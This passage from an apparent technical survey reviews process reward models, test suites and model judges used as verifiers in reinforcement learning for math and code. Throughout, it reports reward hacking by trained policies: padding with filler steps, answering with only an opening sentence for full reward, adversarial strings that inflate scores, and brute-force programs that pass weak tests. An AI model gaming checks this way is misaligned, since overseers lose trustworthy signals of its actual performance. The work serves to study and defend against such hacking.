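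Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In one of them, the Zurich experiment, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step meant that runs which would have plateaued were only delayed, but it did not stop the collapse. The two corrections for known error rates have been tested even less. Both assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether a rollout is correct, which stops being true once a policy learns to trigger the error.

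## Checking the steps of a solution instead of only its result

If one mistake in a twenty-step rollout makes the final answer wrong, an outcome verifier gives the rollout the same reward as nonsense. It also gives full reward to a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as getting 1/4 from 16/64 by cancelling the sixes. Process supervision scores every step, so it can reward the nineteen good steps and not the false cancellation.

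Credit for partial work matters most when every rollout in a group fails and outcome rewards give no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set, and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO over the data. On a harder set, DAPO-MATH, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%.

When every rollout in a group fails, only the step scores distinguish the rollouts, and GRPO magnifies small differences between them by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four failed rollouts score 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Giving the step scores a small weight in the total reward doesn't change these advantages, because the division cancels the weight. Errors in the step scores therefore affect the advantages as much as they would at full weight, and no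 outcome reward offsets them.

### How step labels are made

PRM800K is the best-known dataset of human labels for training process reward models. People marked each step of many mathematical solutions as right or wrong, but Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of these labels are mistaken.

Steps can be labeled without people by sampling. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a given step, and the step is labeled good if enough continuations, or in some versions any of them, reach the right answer. This estimates the model's chance of success from that point, which is different from whether the step is correct. If a step is sound but the model can finish the problem from there only 10% of the time, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labeled bad. A strong model can also recover from a wrong step, which is then labeled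 good.

Model judges can label steps without an answer key. *Spark* (2025) compares several verdicts from a model, has the model critique its own verdicts, and trains a process reward model on the resulting labels. The judge's mistakes then enter the training data. Formal provers avoid such mistakes, but only for steps translated into a formal language.

The meaning of a process reward model's score depends on the labels used to train it. Skywork's open models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) therefore uses the last step's score as the reward with the Skywork models and the lowest step score with the Qwen model.

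### How step scores become one reward

Each way of combining the scores rewards a different kind of bad solution. The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1. The sound solution has four steps, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. The padded version adds six pointless steps scored 0.50 each, and the wrong version has an error in its third step, which scores 0.10. The last row contains only an opening sentence, which makes no mathematical claim and scores 0.99.

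| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Sound, then padded | 6.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| One wrong step | 2.85 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, because any step with a positive score adds to the total. Taking the minimum or the product penalises padding but favours solutions that have almost no content. The last-step score misses the error in the third row unless the model lowers its later scores in response.

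Policies rewarded for individual steps have learned to pad their solutions. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO and added the sum of each response's step scores to its outcome reward. The policy learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern.", which scored 0.98, and later steps that consisted of one word or an emoji. One response earned 146, when a correct answer by itself earns 1. The policy was also less accurate than one trained on outcomes alone.

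Gao and colleagues propose two fixes, both of which stabilised training. The first subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.8, each filler step in the table would add −0.3 to the total instead of 0.5, and the four sound steps would add nothing. The second uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. Most terms then cancel in the sum, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

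Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum of step scores with the minimum in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, with negative scores for wrong steps, and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. In one example, the first three steps of a nine-step solution plan the work and the other six attempt it, with errors. With the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. This gave the first planning step +2.54 and most of the attempted solution negative credit, so the policy could improve its reward by planning and then stopping. With a softened version of the minimum, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the lowest (−0.32).

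Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, the policies matched the accuracy of outcome-based training in about 30% as many training steps. The model was still not safe to optimise against, since Cheng and colleagues describe policies that learned to write a single step, or none.

### Small error rates on long solutions

A rule that every step must pass turns a small error rate per step into a large one per solution. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. A sound solution of 30 steps then passes with probability

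$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.545$$

The verifier accepts 98% of sound steps but rejects 45% of sound solutions. To accept 90% of sound solutions, it could reject only about 0.35% of sound steps.

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and misses 20% of wrong ones, and a solution passes only if every step does. If the verifier's errors are independent, a correct 30-step solution passes 55% of the time, and one with a single wrong step passes 11% of the time. Youden's J, the pass rate for correct work minus the pass rate for incorrect work, is therefore 0.78 for single steps but only 0.43 for whole solutions. The drop would be smaller if the verifier's errors clustered in the same solutions.

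The rule also favours short solutions. The same verifier passes 82% of sound ten-step solutions, so a policy can raise its reward by combining several inferences into each step, which makes the steps harder to check.

### Process reward models as the only reward

Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH twice, once with outcome rewards and once with the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward. The policy trained on outcomes solved 71.1% of GSM8K problems and 39.8% of MATH-500 problems, while the policy trained on step scores solved 31.2% and 14.2%. Gupta and Joshi's survey prints the GSM8K figures with an arrow between them, but they are the final results of two separate runs, not a decline during one run.

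With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards gave almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, 92.3% and 92.0%. The policy's size may not be the reason, because its training also differed from the smaller policy's. It changed only a small set of added weights, which limits how far a policy can drift, and it allowed responses four times as long. Responses that the process model wrongly scored highly tended to be long, so some of the smaller policy's responses may have hit the 512-token limit before reaching an answer. The choice of process model also mattered, since the smaller policy still solved 36.2% of MATH-500 with a weaker one, Math-Shepherd.

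*VeriGate* shows the clearest sign of hacking when both process models score the same responses. Responses from a policy trained on Qwen's scores averaged 0.51 with Qwen and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. Responses from a policy trained with Agrawal and colleagues' own method averaged 0.20 with Qwen and 0.14 with Math-Shepherd. Both policies gave correct answers less than 2% of the time, so the difference in Qwen's scores did not reflect a difference in accuracy.

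Tiwari and colleagues trained a similar 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, with step scores as the only reward. When Skywork's smaller process model provided the scores, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then tested how much of the gain in reward depended on style. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 and the trained model's scored 0.641. When GPT-4o reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, a loss of 43% of the gain.

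The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, because rewording doesn't remove elaborate but wrong mathematics. The problems were also far too hard for the model from the start, and the paper doesn't compare the results with a run that used outcome rewards. It shows that the reward can rise without accuracy rising, but not how much such training lowers accuracy.

With the Qwen process model and the minimum score, the policy reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps, but its accuracy was zero (last row of the earlier table). It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

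Inspecting the models before training would not have predicted this collapse. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight held-out solutions, the strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the Qwen model's. There was a better hint of the weakness in another test, where deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, so the score depended little on the problem being solved.

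Process rewards can also fail because the model learns nothing from them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried model judges, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the policy's uncertainty. None provided a useful signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Any plausible step reward suited only one kind of task, such as linear algebra but not logical inference.

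### Step scores alongside an outcome check

Agrawal and colleagues address this problem by using the process model only when every rollout in a group fails. If at least one passes, training uses the ordinary outcome rewards. If all fail, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores, relative to the group average.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from the paper's results.

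| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step, always | 21.7 |
| Separate credit for each step, only when all rollouts fail | 27.8 |

Restricting when the process model's scores are used made more difference than refining how it assigns credit. Even the crude product, which did much damage as the only reward, did no harm on average when used only in groups where every solution failed. The improvement over outcome rewards is modest. The paper reports an average gain of about 20%, but that is a mean of relative gains, dominated by one benchmark where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. A variant of GRPO that uses only outcomes averaged 26.6.

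The method doesn't rule out reward hacking on the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing from a trick that shifts or rescales every score in a group equally. But the policy still gains from a trick that appears in only some rollouts. Padding a solution could be such a trick, because the credit is a sum.

*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) uses step scores in every group but centres them separately for correct and wrong rollouts. The scores can then raise a well-presented wrong solution relative to other wrong ones, but they can't raise wrong solutions as a class relative to correct ones. Cheng and colleagues got their best policy by supplementing the process rewards with only 10% verifiable rewards, and it averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. However, the outcome check accepted some long and highly repetitive solutions, which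 could make training collapse within five updates.

A fixed process model also loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, according to evidence Gupta and Joshi cite from PRIME. This method keeps retraining its process model on the policy's latest rollouts, with the outcome verdicts as labels. No one has to label individual steps, but the process model can only be as reliable as the outcome verifier. If that verifier accepts a hack, the process model will learn to reward the steps that lead to it.

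### Penalties for bad steps

In many tasks, a program can recognise a bad step more easily than a good one. For example, it is hard to tell whether a software agent is making progress on a repair, but easy to detect that it has deleted a database. Li and Shi therefore penalise forbidden actions while still rewarding the final outcome. They check each action against a fixed set of rules and apply the penalty only to the tokens of the action that broke a rule.

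The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, with five runs per setting. Agents trained only on outcomes took 3.71 harmful actions per episode, and adding the penalty reduced this to 0.66. Productive actions rose from 4 to about 13 per episode, so the agent did not reduce harm by doing less. Success rates were 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference within the variation between runs. Because success was so rare, the experiment can't show whether the penalty would lower a more capable agent's success rate.

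A penalty needs to be paired with an outcome reward. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They also advise against penalising a lack of progress, since agents can avoid that penalty just as easily, and recommend a small reward for the permitted alternative, such as checking a precondition before acting. Their agents also needed a few scripted examples of the permitted behaviour, because training can't reinforce what the policy never tries.

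### Steps that a prover can check

When a proof checker verifies the steps, training can safely reward progress as well as the final result. Li and Shi rewarded each step that Lean confirmed had reduced the number of goals left to prove. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success on a set of algebra theorems in 4.4 iterations on average, versus 7.0 with outcome rewards alone. At 30 billion parameters, the averages were 5.4 and 8.5, and three of the five outcome-only runs diverged. A more cautious optimiser prevented the divergence but took 19.2 iterations.

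Partial credit gave no signal in software repair. Li and Shi measured progress by the share of hidden tests passed, but early in training no rollout passed any. Partial credit helps only if the policy sometimes makes partial progress. A developer can check this with a few rollouts before training.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to logic puzzles in ordinary language whose answers are true, false or unknown. The policy has to argue for all three possibilities and write a formal proof for the first two. Lean checks the proofs during training, and each line of argument gets its own advantage besides the one for the final answer. The policy can therefore earn credit for a valid proof when its final answer is wrong, and lose credit for an invalid proof when its answer is right.

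Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 6.4 for Qwen3-4B and 5.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the best alternative for each model. Training accounts for only part of the gain, because the finished system can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times. Lean can't check the argument that the answer is unknown, so that part gets no reward for validity.

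### Accepting bad steps or rejecting good ones

A step verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. In *Verify to Amplify*, a theoretical study of chain-of-thought verification, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) examine the tradeoff between these errors by asking how few total mistakes a verifier can make under a limit on soundness errors. The verifier checks solutions one at a time, and these may come in any order and may depend on its earlier verdicts. After each verdict, it learns where the first wrong step was.

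Allowing a verifier one more soundness error (accepting a wrong step) can greatly reduce its completeness errors (rejecting valid steps). Suppose solutions use 1,000 kinds of step, exactly one kind is invalid, and the verifier isn't told which. If it may never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each kind until it learns that the kind is valid, which can mean 999 wrong rejections. If it may make one soundness error, it can accept everything until the invalid kind appears, learn from that mistake, and make no more errors. Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of completeness errors saved this way can be arbitrarily large. They also define a quantity that gives the best achievable trade-off between the two kinds of error for any class of verifiers.

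When a model can retry a step, soundness errors (accepting wrong steps) matter more than rejecting correct ones. Suppose a model's next step is correct 20% of the time, and it keeps trying until the verifier accepts a step. If the verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong steps and rejects 2% of correct ones, 88% of 30-step solutions are fully correct. Rejecting half of the correct steps instead lowers this to 79% and requires about twice as many attempts. But if the verifier rejects 2% of correct steps and accepts 5% of wrong ones, only 0.4% of solutions are fully correct.

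There is less reason to favour soundness in reinforcement learning, because a rejected rollout gets no second chance and training makes the policy less likely to produce it again. Strict checking therefore loses correct solutions, as in the 30-step example, but accepting a wrong step that the policy can learn to repeat is still the greater danger.

The theory also supports updating the verifier as the policy changes. Balcan and colleagues show that a verifier trained only on recorded interactions with an expert can make many more soundness errors than one that gets feedback on the solutions its own verdicts lead to. Their results assume that the right verifier belongs to a known class and that feedback on the first wrong step is reliable. The paper counts a step as correct if it follows from the previous steps, even if it makes no progress, so a perfect verifier of this kind would also accept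 the opening sentence that the Qwen process model accepted.

### What step checking costs

Answer matching uses almost no compute, so nearly all the compute a process model uses is added to the total. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, training on it takes six, and reading it with another model takes two per parameter of that model. A process model the same size as the policy therefore adds about 25% to the arithmetic per rollout. *VeriGate* used a 7-billion-parameter process model to score rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which more than doubles the arithmetic per rollout. Elapsed time increases less, because a model can read a finished solution much faster than it can write one. Using the process model only on groups where every rollout fails would cut the extra arithmetic by more than half on MATH but by only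 about a fifth on DAPO-MATH.

Creating the labels can take far more compute than using them. Sampling eight continuations from each step of a 30-step solution means generating about as much text as 120 full solutions. Yao and colleagues, who work on coding agents, consider this sampling impractical for long tasks. Asking a strong model for each verdict avoids the labelling, but at the Claude Sonnet 5 prices mentioned earlier, each verdict costs far more than one from a small trained scorer.

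Checking each step with Lean can leave accelerators idle for more of the time than checking whole proofs did in Milikic and colleagues' runs. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving runs, the accelerator produced a step in milliseconds and then sat idle for seconds while Lean checked it, so its utilisation stayed below 10%.

The extra computation has been worthwhile when it shortened training enough to outweigh what it added to each step. If Cheng and colleagues' process model added 25% to each step, reaching the same accuracy in 30% of the steps would cut total computation to about 38% of the original, not counting the human labeling or the training of the process model. The extra computation has also helped on problems that the policy couldn't yet solve. Agrawal and colleagues trained their small model only on the 2,969 MATH problems where every attempt still failed after a first round of training.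 The model then solved 20.0% of MATH-500 with outcome rewards and 35.0% with their method. On easier material, where the outcome check already provides a signal, their 7-billion-parameter policy gained nothing on GSM8K and less than a point on MATH-500.

Judging partial work can reduce the tokens used in training when rollouts are long. Yao and colleagues stopped coding agents partway through a task and had a judge score the unfinished work against task-specific criteria. The policy trained this way solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for one trained on full rollouts scored by tests, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. That figure excludes the earlier full rollouts and test results that a stronger model used to write the criteria. The judge agreed with the tests on only about 60% to 65% of pairs, so the similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two rewards favour the same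 behaviour.

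## Making every check cheaper: fewer tests and smaller judges

The simplest way to reduce verification compute is to run a smaller check on every rollout, with fewer or smaller tests for programs and a smaller judge for work that a model judges. Code offers the largest savings. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and competitive programming, with 64 processes checking results in parallel. Checking a batch of 1,024 mathematical answers took 3.9 seconds, while checking the same number of programs took 552.4 seconds, or about 35 seconds of processor time per program. Because of this difference, the team trained on the two subjects separately.

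If a program must pass every test to earn a reward, the checker can easily save some of this time by stopping at the first failure, which doesn't change the verdict. A program that fails half the tests is then rejected after two tests on average. Most of the remaining time goes to programs that pass or nearly pass, and dropping tests can change their verdicts.

### What a shorter test suite misses

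Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a share *s* of all possible inputs. If each test uses an input drawn independently at random, the program passes *n* tests with probability

$$(1-s)^n$$

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Passes 3 tests | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | almost never |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
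| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

If a program is wrong on 5% of inputs, cutting the number of tests from 100 to 10 raises its chance of passing from 0.6% to 60%. If it is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the chance rises only from 90% to 99%, because even 100 tests usually miss the bug. The increase in percentage points is largest for a program that is wrong on about 2.5% of inputs, whose chance of passing goes from 8% to 77%. Catching a wrong program 95% of the time takes about 3/*s* tests, where *s* is the fraction of inputs it gets wrong. That is about 60 tests for the 5% program and 3,000 for the 0.1% program.

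The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that their inputs are typical. Real test suites break both assumptions. If 100 tests are small variations on ten inputs, they catch little more than ten tests would. A test written for a known difficulty, such as an empty list, can catch a bug that thousands of random inputs would miss. A developer who drops the repetitive tests and keeps the targeted ones may still catch nearly as many bugs.

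The formula also treats the tests as a random draw, but training normally draws them once and reuses them every time a problem comes up, so a particular wrong program either always passes or always fails. A 60% chance of passing then means that on 60% of such problems, training rewards the wrong program every time it appears. That makes the error systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Drawing new tests at every step would leave the average false-positive rate unchanged, but few wrong programs would pass reliably. In the Zurich arithmetic experiments, policies did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, so ten fresh tests may be safer than ten fixed ones. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a program for each contest problem that generates new tests from a random seed, which would make this practical, but its training experiment doesn't draw new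 tests at every step.

### More tests help only if the tests are right

Early evidence on the number of tests came from choosing among finished programs. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. They had a second model write 100 tests per problem and picked the program that passed the most. Using more tests led them to pick a correct program more often, especially on hard problems. With GPT-4o writing the tests, accuracy rose by about 11 points for programs from Llama3-8B and 5 points for programs from Llama3-70B. More tests could also make up for a weaker test writer. Gemma-2-27B did much worse than Llama3.1-70B when each wrote a single test, but about as well when each wrote 100.

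This way of choosing is forgiving, because a faulty test costs a correct program only one vote in a hundred. Most reinforcement learning on code requires a program to pass every test, so one faulty test is enough to reject a correct program. Suppose each test wrongly rejects correct programs with probability *w*. Youden's J for the whole suite, measured against programs that are wrong on a share *s* of inputs, is then

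$$J(n) = (1-w)^n - (1-s)^n$$

With *w* at 0.5% and *s* at 5%, *J* is 0.35 for 10 tests, 0.70 for 50 and 0.60 for 100. Beyond about 50 tests, each added test rejects more correct programs than wrong ones. Cutting the suite from 100 tests to 50 would save time and improve the reward.

The original CodeContests dataset shows how bad a large test suite can be. It has an average of 101 tests per problem, produced by altering existing inputs. Wang and colleagues found that a third of its generated tests broke the problem's rules, for example by including a cycle in a graph that must not have one. They then ran the tests on 1.72 million human-written contest submissions whose correctness was known. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

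*CodeContests+* used one model-written program to generate inputs and another to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. It also added custom checkers for problems with several right answers. With 25 of the new tests per problem, over 80% more problems had accurate tests than in the original dataset, which used 101. With 98 new tests, almost twice as many did. Quadrupling the number of tests therefore added at most about a tenth to the number of problems with accurate tests, much less than correcting the tests had.

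### Training on better tests

Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same problems with the old and the new tests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the new tests raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are small for such a large improvement in the tests. They may even overstate the benefit, because the team trained only on problems where the new tests were at least 90% accurate on both correct and wrong submissions. The effect may be small because the worst of the old tests rejected every program, which wastes computation but doesn't reward the policy for wrong answers.

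*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* compares ways of producing tests, limiting each to about 40 tests per problem. Its method, RobustTests, has a model write nearly correct programs, then generates tests that at least one of these programs fails. It removes invalid tests, groups the rest by which faulty programs they catch, and picks some from each group. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with each set of tests.

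| Source of the 40 tests | Reward | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests (generator programs) | All or nothing | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | All or nothing | 65.41 |
| Tests written directly by a model | All or nothing | 65.75 |
| CodeContests-O (tests refined using feedback) | All or nothing | 66.21 |
| RobustTests | All or nothing | 67.84 |
| RobustTests | Small partial credit | 68.39 |

With the same number of tests and the same type of reward, choosing tests for variety raised scores by 2.4 points over CodeContests+. The two parts of the method that made the tests more thorough each added about a point. Removing the check for invalid tests lowered scores by 1.8 points, so faulty tests seem to have mattered at least as much as missing ones. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so differences of a point could be due to chance.

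Even after this check, a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly and each rejected correct programs, only 1.5% of 40-test suites would be free of them. The policy could hardly have learned from such suites, so the invalid tests are probably concentrated in certain problems. Partial credit, which gives a program that fails some tests at most a tenth of a point, helped more when the researchers left the invalid tests in. With partial credit, a program that fails only one faulty test still scores higher than one that fails most of the tests.

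Developers can also save time by testing on smaller inputs, but these tests may accept programs that are far too slow. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to write fast programs. The original tests for their contest problems ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so measurement noise could decide which program looked faster. With these tests, adding running time to the reward improved their speed-sensitive score by at most 5%.

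With larger inputs, separate machines for timing and a redesigned reward, the share of attempts that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Running the tests on the training machines would have needed less hardware, but the timings there were too unreliable. The same code's rank among human solutions varied by 41 percentile points on average between runs.

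### Weak tests in training: conflicting results

None of these experiments shows what happens to a policy when weak tests keep accepting wrong programs. Three other papers address this but reach conflicting conclusions.

Chen and colleagues added problems with weak tests to their training set and saw accuracy on held-out contest problems drop suddenly partway through training. They suspect the policy learned to ignore edge cases or to write brute-force solutions that are too slow for large inputs. However, the problems with weak tests came from outside sources, so something else about them could have caused the drop. In a second experiment, they added problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, and accuracy levelled off early. They suggest the policy abandoned correct algorithms because faulty tests rejected them. The paper shows the results of both experiments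 only as curves.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the MBPP study that Gupta and Joshi describe, which comes closest to directly comparing small and large test suites. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one set of runs and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other. Before the experiment, Zhang registered the analysis and set 1.5 points as the smallest loss that would count as harmful.

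The three-test suites raised the training reward by 8.4 points, and about 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the larger suites. But on 292 held-out tasks, the policies trained with three tests scored 0.2 points lower than those trained with the larger suites. The upper confidence limit for this loss was 0.75 points, and it was below 1.5 points for two other models of about a billion parameters. Zhang scored the held-out tasks with the larger suites, which should have widened the gap by favouring the policies trained on them.

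But training improved both versions by less than 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test suites and judged only 48% to be really wrong. Most of the others failed because of a faulty test, an input outside the task's rules, a mismatched convention or a time limit. The true share of false positives among rewarded programs was therefore probably closer to 7% than to 15%.

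In the third study, false negatives did more damage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used Claude and GPT models to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from open-source software in which hidden tests decide the reward. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that the models had run and considered reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests the models assessed, 55% had at least one faulty test. One such test required a warning to match the original developers' exact wording, which was not in the bug report. They also found that at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks were wrong.

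They repaired or removed the tasks with faulty tests and trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks with matched difficulty, using three seeds for each. Training on audited tasks gave scores of 62.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.2% on the newer SWE-bench Pro, compared with 60.2% and 53.5% for the original tasks. Training on the original tasks did not improve the model's SWE-bench Pro score over its untrained score.

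Dropping every task that the model never solves is a common shortcut, but it did not improve the average score. In the original set, 74% of such tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, but these tasks give almost no training signal. The harmful tasks were those that the model sometimes solved, where faulty tests affected about a fifth of the groups that gave a signal. In one group of eight patches, all added the required warning, but only two happened to match the hidden wording, so training favoured those two.

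Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from removing these misleading groups, because the audited set also contained more hard tasks that the model could eventually solve, which gave it additional signal.

They then added 493 tests to 143 of the audited tasks, which caught about a quarter of the false positives. The training reward on those tasks fell by 13 points, almost entirely because the tests were stricter, since policies that had never trained on the new tests passed them nearly as often as policies that had. Scores on the two benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so these scores couldn't have shown whether the policy was writing fewer wrong patches.

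### What could explain the disagreement

| Experiment | Policy size | Change to the reward | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: contest problems | 7 or 14 billion | Added problems with weak tests | Sudden drop during training |
| Zhang: MBPP | 1.5 billion | 3 tests per task in place of 105 | Loss of 0.2 points, probably below 0.75 |
| Zhang and colleagues: SWE-Gym | 9 billion | Repaired or removed tasks that reject correct fixes | Gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points |
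| Zhang and colleagues: SWE-Gym | 9 billion | Added tests that catch a quarter of false positives | No detectable change |

One possible explanation is that some wrong programs share an approach that the policy can learn. A policy that writes brute-force solutions can pass many weak suites with the same approach, so every success reinforces it. The MBPP errors had much less in common. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained models already made most of these mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suites did not grow during training. Training with the weak tests therefore left existing errors uncorrected but apparently did not add new ones. If this explanation is right, the number of wrong programs that pass matters less than whether many of them pass by using the same approach.

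Training length probably matters too. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the original and audited tasks gave similar results for the first 40 steps, so a run that stopped there would not have shown a difference. The policy trained on the original tasks then fell from 52.5% to 48.0% on a development set, while the one trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The MBPP errors did not grow over 800 steps, but Zhang ran that longer experiment only with the two other models. For one of them, it probably would not have detected a rise of four points.

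The new SWE-Gym tests may also have been too limited to have an effect, since they covered just over a quarter of the tasks and missed most of the false positives. Zhang and colleagues mention another project, Arctic-SWE, which reports a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks whose tests had been too loose, though that result comes from single runs.

The MBPP comparison is the best controlled of these experiments, but its models were very small and barely improved. Chen and colleagues' models gained up to 14 points on LiveCodeBench over their full training, but their comparison is the least controlled. Together, the experiments suggest that weak tests can be good enough for a short run on simple tasks. They don't justify cutting tests in a long run on problems where speed and unusual inputs matter.

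Part of the budget may be better used to audit the tests, because an audit happens once, whereas extra tests must run on every rollout. The audit may not even need to run alternative fixes. When Claude and GPT rated SWE-Gym's tests without running any, their verdicts agreed with the full audit on 91% and 95% of tasks, respectively. Nobody has yet trained a policy on tasks filtered this way.

### Smaller judges

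To test the effect of a smaller judge, Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a judge model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. They trained Qwen3-8B with two different judges and measured its progress by running the real tests.

| Source of the reward | Best validation score | Final validation score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 70.4 | 65.2 |
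| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Real tests | 90.0 | 88.4 |

With the small judge, the policy's score peaked at about step 40 and then declined, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the small one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, but the 17-point gap between them is far larger than the roughly one-point variation between runs with real tests.

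The smaller judge may not have saved much computation, because the larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The main saving would have been in memory.

Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a threshold for how good a judge has to be, and accuracy alone couldn't provide one. If 90% of rollouts are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate but gives no training signal. A judge that accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 20% of wrong ones is only 81% accurate on the same rollouts, yet its *J* is 0.7. But *J* doesn't measure whether the policy can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes.

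A small judge can work well on a narrow task, as the specially trained judges in *DecomposeRL* did. For a general-purpose judge, better information can help more than a larger model. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) scores judges against human labels on whether a repair task's tests match its description. With three votes each, Qwen-Plus had an F1 score of 76.3 out of 100 and the larger Qwen-Max had 75.0. Showing Qwen-Max worked examples raised its score to 78.7, and adding the reference fix raised it to 81.2.

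### When a better verifier barely improves training

A verifier can be much more accurate on a fixed set of answers without producing a much better policy. *CodeContests+* nearly doubled the number of problems with accurate tests but improved the trained model by only one to three points. On MBPP, using 35 times as many tests made almost no difference. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with reward models, the model with the higher *J* produced the worse policy.

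The SWE-Gym audit helps to explain this. An accuracy figure includes every wrong verdict, but GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards. Tasks that had faulty tests and that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups in training on the original set, but only 0.9% of the groups that gave a signal. Correcting those verdicts by rejecting fewer patches could help the policy, but removing the tasks would raise the verifier's measured accuracy and leave training almost unchanged. The error rate within mixed-reward groups is a more useful measure, and a developer can estimate it from a sample of the policy's own rollouts.

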